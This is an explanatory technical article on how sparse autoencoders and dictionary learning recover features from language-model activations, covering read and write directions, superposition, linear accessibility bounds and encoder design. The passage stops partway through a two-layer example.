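# How Choices in Sparse Dictionary Learning Affect Whether Later Layers Can Read the Learned Features

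## What it means for a later layer to read a feature

Sparse dictionary learning is a method for describing what goes on inside a trained neural network. A language model splits text into short units called tokens, and each of its layers holds a list of numbers, called an *activation*, for every token. The individual numbers are hard to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a small language model in which one neuron fired on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Dictionary learning rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions, chosen from hundreds or many thousands learned from data. Many of these directions are much easier to label than neurons. In the same small model, one direction corresponded to Arabic script and another to DNA sequences.

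The labels, however, play no part in the network's computation. The weights of the later layers determine what the network does with an activation, and training fixed those weights before anyone built the dictionary. A dictionary can therefore make sense to a person and still fail to match the variables that the later layers use. A *model feature* is a variable that the network's later weights read and use, while a *learned feature* is one coordinate of a trained dictionary's code. People who build dictionaries hope that learned features track model features, and how closely they do depends on what "read" means.

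### Layers, directions and reading in one step

Most language models are transformers, whose layers pass information to each other through a shared vector called the *residual stream*. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a running sum. It starts as the token's embedding, the vector the model looks up for that token, and every layer adds its output. A layer multiplies the stream by one weight matrix to get its input, then multiplies its result by another before adding it back. What one layer adds stays in the stream until another layer cancels it, so a layer near the end can read what a layer near the beginning wrote.

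The two kinds of layer are attention layers, which move information from one token's stream to another's, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which apply a linear map and then a nonlinearity to one token at a time. Each neuron in an MLP multiplies the activation $x$ by its weights $w$ entry by entry, sums the results to get the dot product $w \cdot x$, adds a constant, and applies a simple nonlinear function. In the simplest models that function is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. A neuron's output therefore depends on earlier layers only through $w \cdot x$.

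Suppose a residual stream has only two numbers and must store two variables: whether the text is about a cat, and whether the text is happy. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) uses the same two variables. In our example, earlier layers add the vector (1, 0) when the text is about a cat and (0.6, 0.8) when it is happy. These vectors are the *write directions* of the two features. For a happy text about a cat, the residual stream holds their sum, (1.6, 0.8).

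A representation is linear when each feature has a direction and the activation is the sum of the active features' directions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) argues that this suits neural networks because it makes features "linearly accessible", meaning that a neuron in the next layer can use its weights to select a feature and respond to it consistently in one step. Suppose a network instead marked the presence of a cat by giving two numbers the same sign and its absence by giving them opposite signs. The two numbers would fully determine whether a cat was present, but no single dot product could extract that information, so the network would need another layer to do it.

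Which weights should a cat neuron have? The obvious choice is the write direction itself, (1, 0), and it goes wrong. A happy text without a cat has the activation (0.6, 0.8), and its dot product with (1, 0) is 0.6, so the neuron responds to a cat that is not there. The weights (1, −0.75) do better:

| Text | Activation | Dot product with (1, 0) | Dot product with (1, −0.75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat, not happy | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
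| happy, no cat | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | 0 |
| happy cat | (1.6, 0.8) | 1.6 | 1 |

The vector (1, −0.75) is the cat feature's *read direction*. It works because it is perpendicular to the write direction of "happy". Garg and colleagues state the general rule. If feature $j$ has value $z_j$ and write direction $a_j$, then reading with the vector $b_i$ gives

$$b_i \cdot x = \sum_j z_j \,(b_i \cdot a_j).$$

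For this reading to be close to $z_i$, the vector $b_i$ must have a dot product near 1 with feature $i$'s write direction and near 0 with every other feature's. The write directions may overlap, as they do in the example. Garg and colleagues call a feature linearly accessible when the error of such a reading stays below a stated bound on every input in a stated set. The bound and the set both matter, because a feature can be easy to read on one kind of text and nearly impossible to read on another.

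The read and write directions can in principle be almost perpendicular, as a construction in the same paper shows. But separating them amplifies noise. In the small example, the read direction has length 1.25, so it magnifies any noise along it by a quarter. Garg and colleagues prove that if both vectors must have a length near 1 and the readings must be accurate, the two directions have to nearly coincide.

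Two variables fit into two numbers without loss. If we add a third, such as whether the text is a question, an exact read direction for "cat" has to be perpendicular to the write directions of both "happy" and "question". Unless those two directions lie on one line, they span the plane, and only the zero vector is perpendicular to both. Any nonzero read direction for "cat" then also picks up a contribution from "happy", "question" or both, which is called *interference*. Having more features than dimensions, so that their directions overlap, is called *superposition*.

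Networks can tolerate interference between features when the features are sparse, meaning that few are active on any one input. Elhage and colleagues trained tiny ReLU networks on artificial data with five features and two dimensions. When the features were always active, the networks stored the two most important ones on perpendicular axes and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the networks stored all five, with their directions arranged as a pentagon. The nonlinearity helps by removing some of the interference. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three features whose directions lie 120 degrees apart in a plane. When only one is active, the readings for the other two are negative, so the ReLU sets them to zero and recovery is exact. When all three are equally active, their directions cancel, and the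 activation is the same as if none were active. So what a later layer can read depends on which features tend to occur together as well as on their geometry. A purely linear reader also needs more dimensions than an unrestricted one.

### The sparse autoencoder

In the example the write directions are known. In a trained network nobody knows them, and the *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is the standard tool for estimating them. It is itself a small neural network with an encoder and a decoder. Bricken and colleagues trained theirs on the activations of an MLP layer with 512 neurons, using 8 billion data points, and made dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 learned features. For an activation $x$, the encoder computes a code $f$ and the decoder a reconstruction $\hat{x}$:

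$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_d.$$

Each entry of $f$ is the value of one learned feature. The matching row of $W_e$ is its read direction and the matching column of $W_d$, which has length 1, is its write direction; $b_e$ and $b_d$ are constant offsets. Training adjusts all of these to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X} \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_1 .$$

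The first term is the squared reconstruction error, averaged over the data set $X$. The second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the entries of the code, multiplied by $\lambda$. Without it the encoder could use thousands of features on every token, and the code would be no easier to interpret than the activation. The L1 penalty controls the average number of active features per token (the *L0*) only indirectly, because it depends on the size of the entries as well as how many are active. A later variant called TopK drops the penalty and instead keeps a fixed number of the largest entries for each token, setting the others to zero. This makes dictionaries easier to compare, since two of them can be set to have the same L0.

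This kind of encoder computes each feature with a dot product, an offset and a ReLU, which is almost what an MLP neuron does. Bricken and colleagues chose it partly for this similarity, because they worried that a more sophisticated search might find features that the network itself cannot read.

Older autoencoders often tie the encoder to the decoder, so that each feature is read and written along the same direction. The cat neuron shows why separate directions might be better, and trained dictionaries support this. Bricken and colleagues found three learned features for different sorts of base64 text (a way of writing binary data as letters and digits). The features had similar write directions, but their read directions tilted away from one another, which reduced confusion between them. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who replicated the work, reported in a comment published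 with it that the median cosine similarity between a feature's two directions was only 0.5, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 a right angle. Nanda's explanation is that the encoder has to detect a feature amid interference from similar ones, while the decoder has to represent it.

The gap between a feature's read and write directions can be smaller. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) reports high alignment between them in SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. It still identifies a feature with both vectors, the one that reads from the residual stream and the one that writes into it, where earlier work had usually named only the write direction. This seems the right way to settle the recurring question of which set of weights holds the "true" feature direction, because a feature has two directions.

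### Three meanings of "readable"

Suppose an SAE has reconstructed every activation in the example. Three tests could plausibly show whether the cat variable is still readable, and they can give different results.

One test, called a *refitted readout*, trains a new linear predictor of "cat" on the reconstructions and measures its accuracy. This shows whether the information survived, but it is weak evidence about whether the network can still read it, because the network's own weights are not refitted. Suppose the reconstruction rotates every activation by a quarter turn, replacing (p, q) with (−q, p). The new predictor would learn the weights (0.75, 1) and recover the cat variable perfectly. The original cat neuron, with its weights still at (1, −0.75), would get −0.75 for a cat, −1.25 for a happy text and −2 for a happy cat. The ReLU would set all of these to zero, so the neuron would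 never fire. Deshpande (2026) proves in *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* that rotating the activations does not change the refitted predictions of ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large weights.

What the unchanged later layers do is the second test, *frozen-model reading*. One puts the reconstruction in the place of the original activation, lets the rest of the network run and compares the outputs. No competent SAE would be a quarter turn off, since the squared error rules it out. But an SAE always makes some error, and squared error is indifferent to which variable suffers. Let one reconstruction overstate the cat component by half and another overstate the happy component by half. Both have a squared error of 0.25 when the component is present, and both can come from equally sparse codes. Yet the cat neuron gives 1.5 for a cat under the first and the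 correct 1 under the second. (Refitted readouts have the same problem. Deshpande constructs pairs of reconstructions that tie on error and on L0, and each of which preserves a target that the other distorts.)

The third test, *concentration*, is whether one or a few learned features capture the concept. Suppose a dictionary has one learned feature for cats in unhappy texts, one for happy texts without cats, and one for happy cats. It rebuilds every activation in the example exactly, so the later layers respond just as before and a refitted readout is perfect. But it has no single feature for cats, so anyone who looks for cats with the first feature will miss all the happy ones. The training loss is even lower for this dictionary than for one with separate "cat" and "happy" features. For a happy cat, the separate features give an L1 penalty of 1 + 1 = 2, whereas the combined feature gives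 the length of (1.6, 0.8), about 1.79, and reduces the number of active features from two to one.

Refitted readouts, frozen-model reading and concentration also diverge in real models, though by modest amounts. Deshpande trained three pairs of SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. One SAE in each pair used the usual reconstruction loss, and the other added a term that rewards agreement between refitted readouts of the original and of the reconstruction. Reconstruction error was practically equal within each pair, but the extra term cut the distortion of refitted readouts by 10.6 to 11.4%. Results for frozen-model reading were mixed. On ordinary web text, the network's output stayed slightly closer to the original (by 1 to 2.6%), but on a task where the model must choose which of two names completes a sentence, accuracy was 0.9 to 2.4 percentage points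 lower. Concentration did not improve. In a pair of SAEs for another small model, Pythia-160M, classifiers limited to five learned features did marginally worse on 60 families of concepts with the new loss than without it. A single pair is too little evidence to conclude that the new loss harms concentration, but it does show that improving refitted readouts does not automatically improve concentration.

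The gap between the first test and the second can also be very large without any dictionary. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained two-layer transformers to continue strings of nested brackets, a task in which one can compute every relevant variable exactly. A linear probe, a refitted readout on the original activations, could recover how deeply nested a position was, with a correlation of 0.67 on the harder versions of the task. Yet deleting the directions that the probe used did not lower accuracy. When Sharma and colleagues instead blocked the one attention link from a closing bracket to the opening bracket it had to match, accuracy on distant pairs fell by 97 percentage points, while blocking a random link lowered it by about 1.4 points. Further interventions suggest that the decodable directions help to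 determine where attention goes, so the network may use them even though it can do without them.

Later layers can also use information that a linear probe can barely read. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) describes vision transformers that count objects in an image. In the middle layers, changing the activations at the objects' positions affected the answer, although a linear probe could barely read the count from them. In the final layer, the probe read the count well at those positions, but changing the activations no longer affected the answer. A probe's success or failure therefore doesn't prove whether the model uses a variable.

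Frozen-model reading can be tested in two ways. Swapping in a whole reconstruction tests the dictionary as a whole, while *ablation* tests a single learned feature by setting it to zero in the running model and measuring what changes. Shi and colleagues put these tests on separate levels of a six-level scale for claims about features. The scale starts with "some decoder can find it in the activation" and ends with an account that predicts how the network would behave under changes nobody has yet tried. They warn that the levels are kinds of evidence, and that meeting one level does not imply meeting the one below. A dictionary can pass the whole-reconstruction test even when many of its features correspond to nothing in particular, as the dictionary with no cat feature does.

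### The 2023 criteria for a good decomposition

Bricken and colleagues set out three conditions under which a dictionary would help to interpret a network. First, people should be able to describe when each feature is active, in terms that remain accurate across varied data. Second, they should be able to interpret how changing the feature's value affects subsequent layers, and this interpretation should be consistent with the first description. Third, the features together should account for a significant portion of what the layer does. The first condition concerns human understanding rather than later layers. The second concerns frozen-model reading of individual features, and the third concerns frozen-model reading of all the features together. None of the conditions involves refitted readouts or requires a single learned feature to represent a concept chosen in advance.

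The first two were applied, for example, to the Arabic-script feature. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active, and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. Ablating the feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic characters. Forcing it to its highest observed value partway through a plain list of numbers changed the model's continuation as its label would suggest. According to the paper, this and the other detailed cases were chosen because they were easy to analyse.

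For the third condition, they replaced the layer's activations with the reconstruction and measured how much worse the model's predictions became. The main dictionary, with 4,096 features, preserved 79% of the layer's benefit, and the largest preserved 94.5%. These figures probably overstate how good the reconstructions are, because the zero point is the model with the layer removed, and a model that has abruptly lost a layer predicts very poorly.

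The training loss depends only on the activations, the reconstruction and the code, and uses nothing from any later layer. As Bricken and colleagues point out, the learned features could therefore in theory have reflected only patterns in the text, with no bearing on how the network works. If the features still have sensible effects on the output, those effects are an independent check on them, because the loss did not train for those effects.

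The check has limits. Their model had only one layer, so a feature's effect on the output was close to linear and they could nearly read it off the weights. In a deep network, the effect passes through many further layers. Ablation also shows only that later layers respond to the removed vector. In the example, deleting the "happy cat" feature would stop the cat neuron from firing on happy cats, which fits the label even though no neuron in the network uses "happy cat" as a variable. The check is also independent only if the training loss leaves out the later layers, because preserving the network's output is not a separate test of a dictionary trained to preserve it.

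## How many features a linear reader can tell apart

Three features in two dimensions always interfere, but slight interference may not matter. The error in a later layer's readings depends on the number of dimensions and on how many features are active at once. Garg and colleagues formalized this by asking how many dimensions an activation needs for one dot product per feature to recover every feature's value.

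### The interference matrix

Let $m$ be the number of features and $d$ the number of dimensions. The write directions are the columns of a matrix $A$, and the read directions $b_i$ are the columns of a matrix $B$. A linear representation is $x = Az$, where $z$ lists the feature values. Linear accessibility requires $|b_i \cdot x - z_i| < \varepsilon$ for every feature $i$. Garg and colleagues treat these as separate claims because a linear representation does not guarantee linear accessibility. The readings are $B^\top x = B^\top A z$, so they depend on the read and write directions only through $B^\top A$. Row $i$ of this matrix shows how the reading of feature $i$ responds to each feature. The diagonal entries should be 1. The off-diagonal entries are the interference and should be 0.

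The cat and happy features, with write directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), reach this ideal. The read direction for "cat" was (1, −0.75). For "happy" it is (0, 1.25), which is perpendicular to (1, 0) and has a dot product of 1 with (0.6, 0.8). Therefore

$$B^\top A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.75 \\ 0 & 1.25 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.6 \\ 0 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

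The linear reader recovers both features exactly, even though their write directions have a dot product of 0.6. So overlap between a sparse autoencoder's decoder directions is not in itself evidence that later layers cannot read the features separately.

This works only while there are at least as many dimensions as features. A matrix with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere has rank $m$, but $B^\top A$, which has $m$ rows, has rank at most $d$. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) uses a classical argument to give a lower bound on the interference. If a matrix has rank at most $d$ and $m$ ones on its diagonal, its squared entries sum to at least $m^2/d$. The diagonal accounts for $m$ of this, so the squared interference must sum to at least $m(m-d)/d$, whatever the directions. For three features in two dimensions that is 1.5, spread over six entries,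 so at least one entry has a size of 0.5 or more. Three write directions 120 degrees apart reach this bound if each feature is read along its own write direction, because every off-diagonal entry is then −0.5.

With far more features than dimensions, the typical entry is at least about $1/\sqrt{d}$ in size. For an activation of 4,096 numbers, that is only 0.016, but a hundred such contributions could add up to 1.6, more than the signal itself. Garg and colleagues therefore consider inputs with at most $k$ active features, each with a value between −1 and 1, and ask for the smallest $d$ at which some choice of $A$ and $B$ keeps every reading within $\varepsilon$ of the feature's true value on every such input.

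### When the reader may search

If the reader can be nonlinear, then with a suitable $A$ it can exactly recover every $k$-sparse code when $d$ is of order $k \log(m/k)$. This is a 2006 result from compressed sensing, a branch of signal processing that recovers sparse signals from few measurements. One method that achieves it, basis pursuit, picks the code $z'$ with the smallest sum of absolute values among all codes that would produce the observed activation, meaning $Az' = x$.

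*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) explains why so few dimensions can be enough. The difference between two $k$-sparse codes has at most $2k$ non-zero entries. If $A$ roughly preserves the length of every such vector, two different codes cannot produce the same activation. A random matrix has this property with high probability once $d$ is of order $k \log(m/k)$. This expression is the logarithm of $(m/k)^k$, which is roughly the number of ways to choose which features are active.

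Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, give red, green and blue three write directions 120 degrees apart in a plane. These directions cancel when equally active, so a dark red with values (1/3, 0, 0) and a salmon with values (1, 2/3, 2/3) have the same activation, and no reader, linear or not, can tell them apart. If we allow only colours that use at most two components, each activation corresponds to one colour. A search can then find that colour, but a single dot product may not. The dot product with red's direction is 0.5 both for half-strength red and for full-strength red mixed with full-strength green. A linear reader applies the same weights whatever else is active, so it cannot correct for the green.

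### The price of linear reading

For linear readers, Garg and colleagues prove that $d$ of order $k^2 \log m$ is enough and that $d$ must be at least of order

$$\frac{k^2}{\log k}\,\log\frac{m}{k}.$$

The upper bound comes from random directions. If each entry of $A$ is set to $+1/\sqrt{d}$ or $-1/\sqrt{d}$ by a coin flip and $B = A$, then every diagonal entry of $B^\top A$ is exactly 1. If every off-diagonal entry is smaller than $\varepsilon/k$ in absolute value, the interference from $k$ active features stays below $\varepsilon$, even if all of it has the same sign. The probability that a given pair of features exceeds this limit is at most $2\exp(-d\varepsilon^2/2k^2)$. There are about $m^2/2$ pairs, so $d$ of order $k^2 \log m / \varepsilon^2$ makes it likely that none does. The factor $k^2$ arises because random overlaps shrink only as $1/\sqrt{d}$, so pushing them below $\varepsilon/k$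 takes $k^2/\varepsilon^2$ dimensions. Because $m$ appears only inside a logarithm, the number of features that a linear reader can handle grows exponentially with $d$ for a fixed number of active features.

A cleverer choice of directions can't avoid the square, because if $d$ is too small, a linear reader must misread some feature on some input. The proof has to work with $B^\top A$ itself. Showing that some write directions must overlap would not be enough, since "cat" and "happy" overlap and a linear reader still recovers both exactly.

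Suppose a row contains $2k$ off-diagonal entries larger than $\varepsilon/k$ in absolute value. At least $k$ of these entries have the same sign. If the only active features are $k$ of those with same-sign entries, the row's own feature is absent, but its reading exceeds $\varepsilon$ in absolute value and is therefore wrong. It remains to find a row with $2k$ such entries.

Noga Alon proved in 2003 that if an $n \times n$ matrix has ones on the diagonal and all its other entries are smaller than $\eta$, its rank is at least of order $\log n / (\eta^2 \log(1/\eta))$. Our matrix has diagonal entries close to 1, since the reader must recover each feature correctly when it occurs alone, and the relevant $\eta$ is about $\varepsilon/k$. When $d$ is below the stated order, the matrix's rank is too low for all its interference to be small. The same holds for the submatrix for any $m/(4k+1)$ features,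 so every group of that size contains at least one pair that interferes badly.

We can get from one bad pair per group to $2k$ bad entries in one row with Turán's theorem, a result about graphs. We draw each feature as a point and join two points with a line if their features interfere by more than $\varepsilon/k$. We know that every group of $m/(4k+1)$ points contains at least one line, so by Turán's theorem the graph must have at least $2km$ lines. Each line stands for at least one bad entry, and there are only $m$ rows, so some row has at least $2k$ bad entries.

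Real neurons and the encoder of a sparse autoencoder also have an offset and an activation function. Garg and colleagues show that neither changes the bound by more than a constant factor. They take features that are either present or absent, and require only that each reading exceed some threshold exactly when its feature is present. The same argument applies under this weaker requirement. An increasing activation function such as the ReLU never reverses the order of two readings, so if a neuron's output separates inputs with a feature from those without it, the dot product already did. The usual one-pass encoder therefore has the same limit as a linear probe with a threshold.

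### A million features, a hundred active

Barin-Pacela and colleagues apply the formulas to a million features with a hundred active at once. With natural logarithms, nonlinear recovery needs $100 \times \ln 10{,}000 \approx 920$ dimensions, and linear recovery needs $(10{,}000/\ln 100) \times \ln 10{,}000 = 20{,}000$. A typical transformer's residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, well above 920 but far below 20,000. If the figures were exact, such a model could store all these features in a way that let a search recover them but not a linear reader.

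These figures are not exact, because both formulas contain an unknown constant, here set to 1. The proof of the linear lower bound also requires $\varepsilon > \sqrt{5}\,k^{3/2}/\sqrt{m}$, which is 2.24 in this case. No feature value exceeds 1, so an error that large would make the readings worthless. Shi and colleagues restate the theorem for numbers of active features that grow no faster than $\log m$, and the natural logarithm of a million is about 14. The linear figure of 20,000 therefore comes from using the formula outside the range in which the theorem holds. The upper bound does not help either, because with $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and its actual constant, the random construction needs about 2.2 million dimensions, more than the one million needed to give each feature its own dimension.

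The interference floor that Borobia and colleagues use has no hidden constant, and it gives a usable answer. Rescale the readings so that every diagonal entry is 1. Since any $k$ features may be active with either sign, the $k$ largest interference entries in a row must add up to less than $e = \varepsilon/(1-\varepsilon)$. The squares of those entries then sum to at most $e^2$, and each remaining entry is smaller than $e/k$. Comparing the total over all rows with the floor gives

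$$d > \frac{m}{1 + e^2\,(1 + m/k^2)}.$$

For a million features, a hundred active and $\varepsilon = 0.5$, this minimum is about 9,800 dimensions. An error of 0.5 is the largest that still lets a threshold halfway between 0 and 1 separate absent features from fully active ones. With $\varepsilon = 0.25$, the minimum rises to about 82,000. So 4,096 dimensions are still too few for a linear reader that must work on every input. No similar bound supports the figure of 920, but 4,096 dimensions would still be enough for a search if the hidden constant is at most about 4.4.

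### Every input or most inputs

The bound covers every input, so it has to hold for whichever hundred of the million features interfere most with some other feature, even if no text ever combines them. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, fixes one set of active features and considers how often random directions would fail for that set. The contributions to the interference then have random signs and partly cancel, so their total grows as $\sqrt{k}$ instead of $k$. The sufficient dimension falls to order $k \log m$, almost the same as for nonlinear recovery. Ivanitskiy and colleagues find the same gap for a reader with a ReLU and an offset. In $d$ dimensions, this reader identifies the active features on almost all inputs when at most order $d/\log m$ features are active. With random directions, the guarantee for every input holds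 only up to order $\sqrt{d/\log m}$ active features. The quadratic growth in dimension therefore comes from requiring both linear reading and success on every input.

Vompa's bound also has explicit constants. In the same example, without noise and with a 1% chance of failure, about 15,300 dimensions are enough:

| Reader and guarantee | Dimensions | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| Search, every input | 920 | formula with its constant set to 1 |
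| Linear, every input | 20,000 | lower-bound formula with its constant set to 1 |
| Linear, every input, error below 0.5 | more than 9,800 | necessary |
| Linear, every input, error below 0.5 | 2.2 million | sufficient with random directions |
| Linear, one set of active features, error below 0.5 | 15,300 | sufficient with 99% probability |

Even the easier guarantee needs more than 4,096 dimensions. With 4,096, it covers at most 26 active features. It is still strict, because an input fails if any of the million readings is off by 0.5 or more.

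If we tolerate a few errors, a rough calculation suggests that 4,096 dimensions may be nearly adequate for reading a million features on typical inputs, even though they are certainly inadequate in the worst case. The calculation treats interference as normally distributed, which Vompa's simulations, with 40,000 trials per setting, support when failures are rare. With random directions, a hundred fully active features produce interference with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{100/4096} \approx 0.16$, so any one reading is off by more than 0.5, in either direction, only about 0.14% of the time. Across a million features, that still leaves roughly 700 absent features with readings above 0.5, alongside the hundred that are present. Raising the threshold to 0.75 lets through only about one absent feature but misses about five of the hundred present ones. The calculation makes the favourable assumption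 that all features are equally strong, and weaker ones would be harder to detect.

A later layer also has an easier task than a dictionary that aims to list every active feature, because it never has to read all million features at once. Garg and colleagues note that a layer with a few thousand neurons contains only a few thousand linear readers. The limits also apply to a single reading step. Vompa points to a proof that transformers can carry out iterative recovery algorithms over several layers, so a model could in principle use features that no one-pass encoder can read. Nobody has shown how far trained models do this, and the experiments with iterative recovery on real activations bear more on how to build a dictionary than on how a model reads its own features.

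Trained dictionaries do not have random directions either. Borobia and colleagues examined 40 released matrices: 24 sparse autoencoder decoders and 16 MLP output weight matrices. For each matrix, they computed a number of active features at which a linear reader with a threshold is certain to fail for at least one feature on at least one input. This number ranged from 13 to 45, which was 4 to 40 lower than for random directions in a matrix of the same shape. Some of the dictionaries, trained on Pythia-160M, keep 64 features active per token, so no such reader can be guaranteed to work on every input. People still use these dictionaries, which is a reason not to reject a dictionary for lacking that guarantee.

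The shortfall relative to random directions seems to come from the model. In all ten layers that Borobia and colleagues compared, sparse autoencoders trained in the same way on a randomly initialised copy of a small language model had nearly as little interference as random directions. These measurements use only the decoder weights, so they also count learned features that never become active and cannot cause interference.

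### Linear and nonlinear superposition

Later layers work with the inputs that actually occur, so an average over those inputs is often more informative than a worst case. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) use such an average to define superposition in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*. They score each feature's recovery by $R^2$, which is 1 minus the ratio of the mean squared error to the feature's variance. Perfect recovery scores 1, and always guessing the feature's average scores 0. A set of features is in superposition if each write direction overlaps with at least one other and some decoder recovers every feature with an $R^2$ of at least $1-\varepsilon$. The set is in *linear superposition* if a linear decoder can do this, and in *nonlinear superposition* if only a nonlinear one can.

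Shi and colleagues work through the smallest case, two features in one dimension with write directions 1 and −1. Each feature is present independently with probability $p$. The activation is 1 when only the first is present, −1 when only the second is, and 0 when both or neither are. One ReLU reads the positive part and another reads the negative part, and they make a mistake only when both features are present. Their $R^2$ is $1 - p/(1-p)$, or about 0.95 when each feature is present 5% of the time. The best linear decoder has an $R^2$ of 0.5 no matter how rare the features are, because no straight line can give 1 at an activation of 1 and 0 at both 0 and −1.

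This is consistent with the result that a ReLU does not change the order of the bound, because the two concern different tasks. A threshold at 0.5 on the raw activation detects the first feature exactly as well as the ReLU does. The ReLU makes the value accurate by removing the negative reading that the other feature causes. A linear probe that predicts values can therefore score poorly on a feature that a single neuron in the next layer could detect almost perfectly.

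### When features occur together

Features in text are correlated, and correlation can make interference useful, whereas the random-direction calculations treat interference as noise. Suppose the words "salt" and "pepper" always appear together. Give both the write direction 1 in a single dimension and read both with the weight 0.5. When both words are present, the activation is 2 and both readings are 1, and when neither is present, both readings are 0. Linear recovery is therefore exact even though the two features share one dimension, and half of each nonzero reading comes from the other feature. The guarantee of Garg and colleagues does not hold here because it also covers texts with "salt" but not "pepper", for which both readings would be 0.5.

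Prieto and colleagues studied this with real word statistics, recording which of the 10,000 most frequent words in a collection of Wikipedia articles, excluding common function words, appeared in each passage. They trained small autoencoders to compress these lists into fewer dimensions and rebuild them with a ReLU. In a model with 1,000 dimensions, the write directions of the twelve months formed a circle that matched how often the months appear together. A linear decoder recovered the months with an $R^2$ of 0.98, although no two of their directions were perpendicular. "December" also adds to the reading for "Christmas", but when all the months are present their contributions nearly cancel, so a list of months does not produce a false reading for "Christmas".

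Such arrangements are most common when there are few dimensions or when training penalises large weights. If every feature has its own direction of length 1, the squared weights sum to about the number of features. Sharing directions along the main patterns in the data reduces that sum to the number of dimensions.

Most words still need the nonlinearity. In a model with 800 dimensions, Prieto and colleagues found the 522 most frequent words in linear superposition and 4,073 others in nonlinear superposition, using a fairly lenient $R^2$ cutoff of 0.5. A single word can depend on both mechanisms. "Beatles" and the band members' surnames had an $R^2$ above 0.5 on ordinary passages, but almost zero when each word appeared alone in the input. In 81% of the test passages that contained "Beatles", the surrounding words improved its reading. Related words raise the reading, and the offset and ReLU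 suppress it when those words occur without "Beatles".

Correlated features thus need fewer dimensions than the bounds suggest, because only a small share of the possible combinations occur. Unusual combinations are harder to read, such as Vompa's example of "Christmas in July", which lacks the context that normally supports the reading. This dependence on context could also mislead someone who tests a dictionary one feature at a time. Writing only the "Beatles" direction into these autoencoders would barely register as "Beatles", even though they read the word well in context. However, these autoencoders are small, and nobody has measured how much of a language model's superposition relies on context in this way.

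Such shapes can also arise without correlation, which affects what one should count as a feature. Prieto and colleagues trained another network on modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, using data in which no two numbers were correlated. Its number representations still formed circles, because the network computes with sines and cosines of angles. Accuracy was 94% when only the directions for those values were kept, and 3% when only those directions were removed. A dictionary with one learned feature per number would describe the circle as many overlapping features, even though the later layers read a few continuous values.

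## Choosing between a one-pass encoder and iterative search

Bricken and colleagues tried several search-based methods before settling on the sparse autoencoder, which uses the usual one-pass encoder. Pairing a dictionary with a search seems attractive because a search over possible codes can recover sparse features from far fewer dimensions than a linear reader needs. They chose the autoencoder because it can train on billions of activations, and because iterative methods might be "too strong", meaning they could recover features that the model itself cannot access.

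### The "too strong" argument

Finding the sparsest code behind an activation is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently, so a network is certainly not doing it. An SAE's encoder works so much like an MLP layer that it should be about as good as one at recovering features from superposition. If a search finds a feature that such an encoder misses, the later layers probably miss it too. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) says that a network could not plausibly use features that only an iterative optimisation can recover.

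The argument from NP-hardness is weaker than it looks, because it applies to finding the sparsest code for any dictionary and any activation. The searches used in practice solve an easier problem, and each step is little more than a matrix multiplication followed by a threshold, which is also what a network layer does.

The comparison with an MLP layer is only partly right. One SAE feature resembles one neuron, but an MLP layer sums the outputs of thousands of neurons before passing the result on. A large enough sum of ReLUs can approximate any continuous function of the activation, including functions that no single neuron computes. Most layers are also followed by many others. The argument is therefore sound for a single neuron in the next layer but much weaker for the rest of the network.

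A weak encoder can also find features that the model doesn't use. In Sharma and colleagues' bracket experiments, a simple linear probe read nesting depth from directions that the network did not need. Limiting the encoder's power rules out some features that the model cannot read, but it does not identify which of the remaining features the model does read.

### Two codes for one activation

The earlier example of three write directions 120 degrees apart shows why the choice between a one-pass encoder and iterative search matters. The directions $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$ each have length 1, so the dot product of any two is −0.5. When features 1 and 2 are active with value 1 and feature 3 is absent, the activation is $x = a_1 + a_2$.

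A one-pass encoder that uses the write directions as read directions gets 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 for feature 1, the same for feature 2, and −0.5 − 0.5 = −1 for feature 3. After the ReLU, its code is (0.5, 0.5, 0). An iterative search looks for nonnegative codes that rebuild $x$ exactly. Because the three write directions sum to zero, these are (1, 1, 0) and any code made by adding the same positive amount to all three of its entries. Of these, (1, 1, 0) is the sparsest and has the smallest sum.

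The next layer receives the two numbers in $x$, so strictly speaking neither code describes its input. The code (1, 1, 0) describes how earlier layers wrote the activation. The code (0.5, 0.5, 0) describes the outputs of three neurons whose weights happen to equal the write directions. It describes the activation poorly, since decoding it gives only half of $x$, but it may describe the next layer's neurons accurately. As with red and green earlier, the neuron for feature 1 also outputs 0.5 when feature 1 is active alone at half strength.

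Two layers are enough to tell these cases apart. Let $z_i$ be the features' true values and $r_i$ the three dot products before the ReLU. Taking differences removes the shared interference, because $r_1 - r_2 = 1.5\,(z_1 - z_2)$. If at least one of the three features is always absent, then

$$z_1 = \tfrac{2}{3}\max(0,\; r_1 - r_2,\; r_1 - r_3).$$
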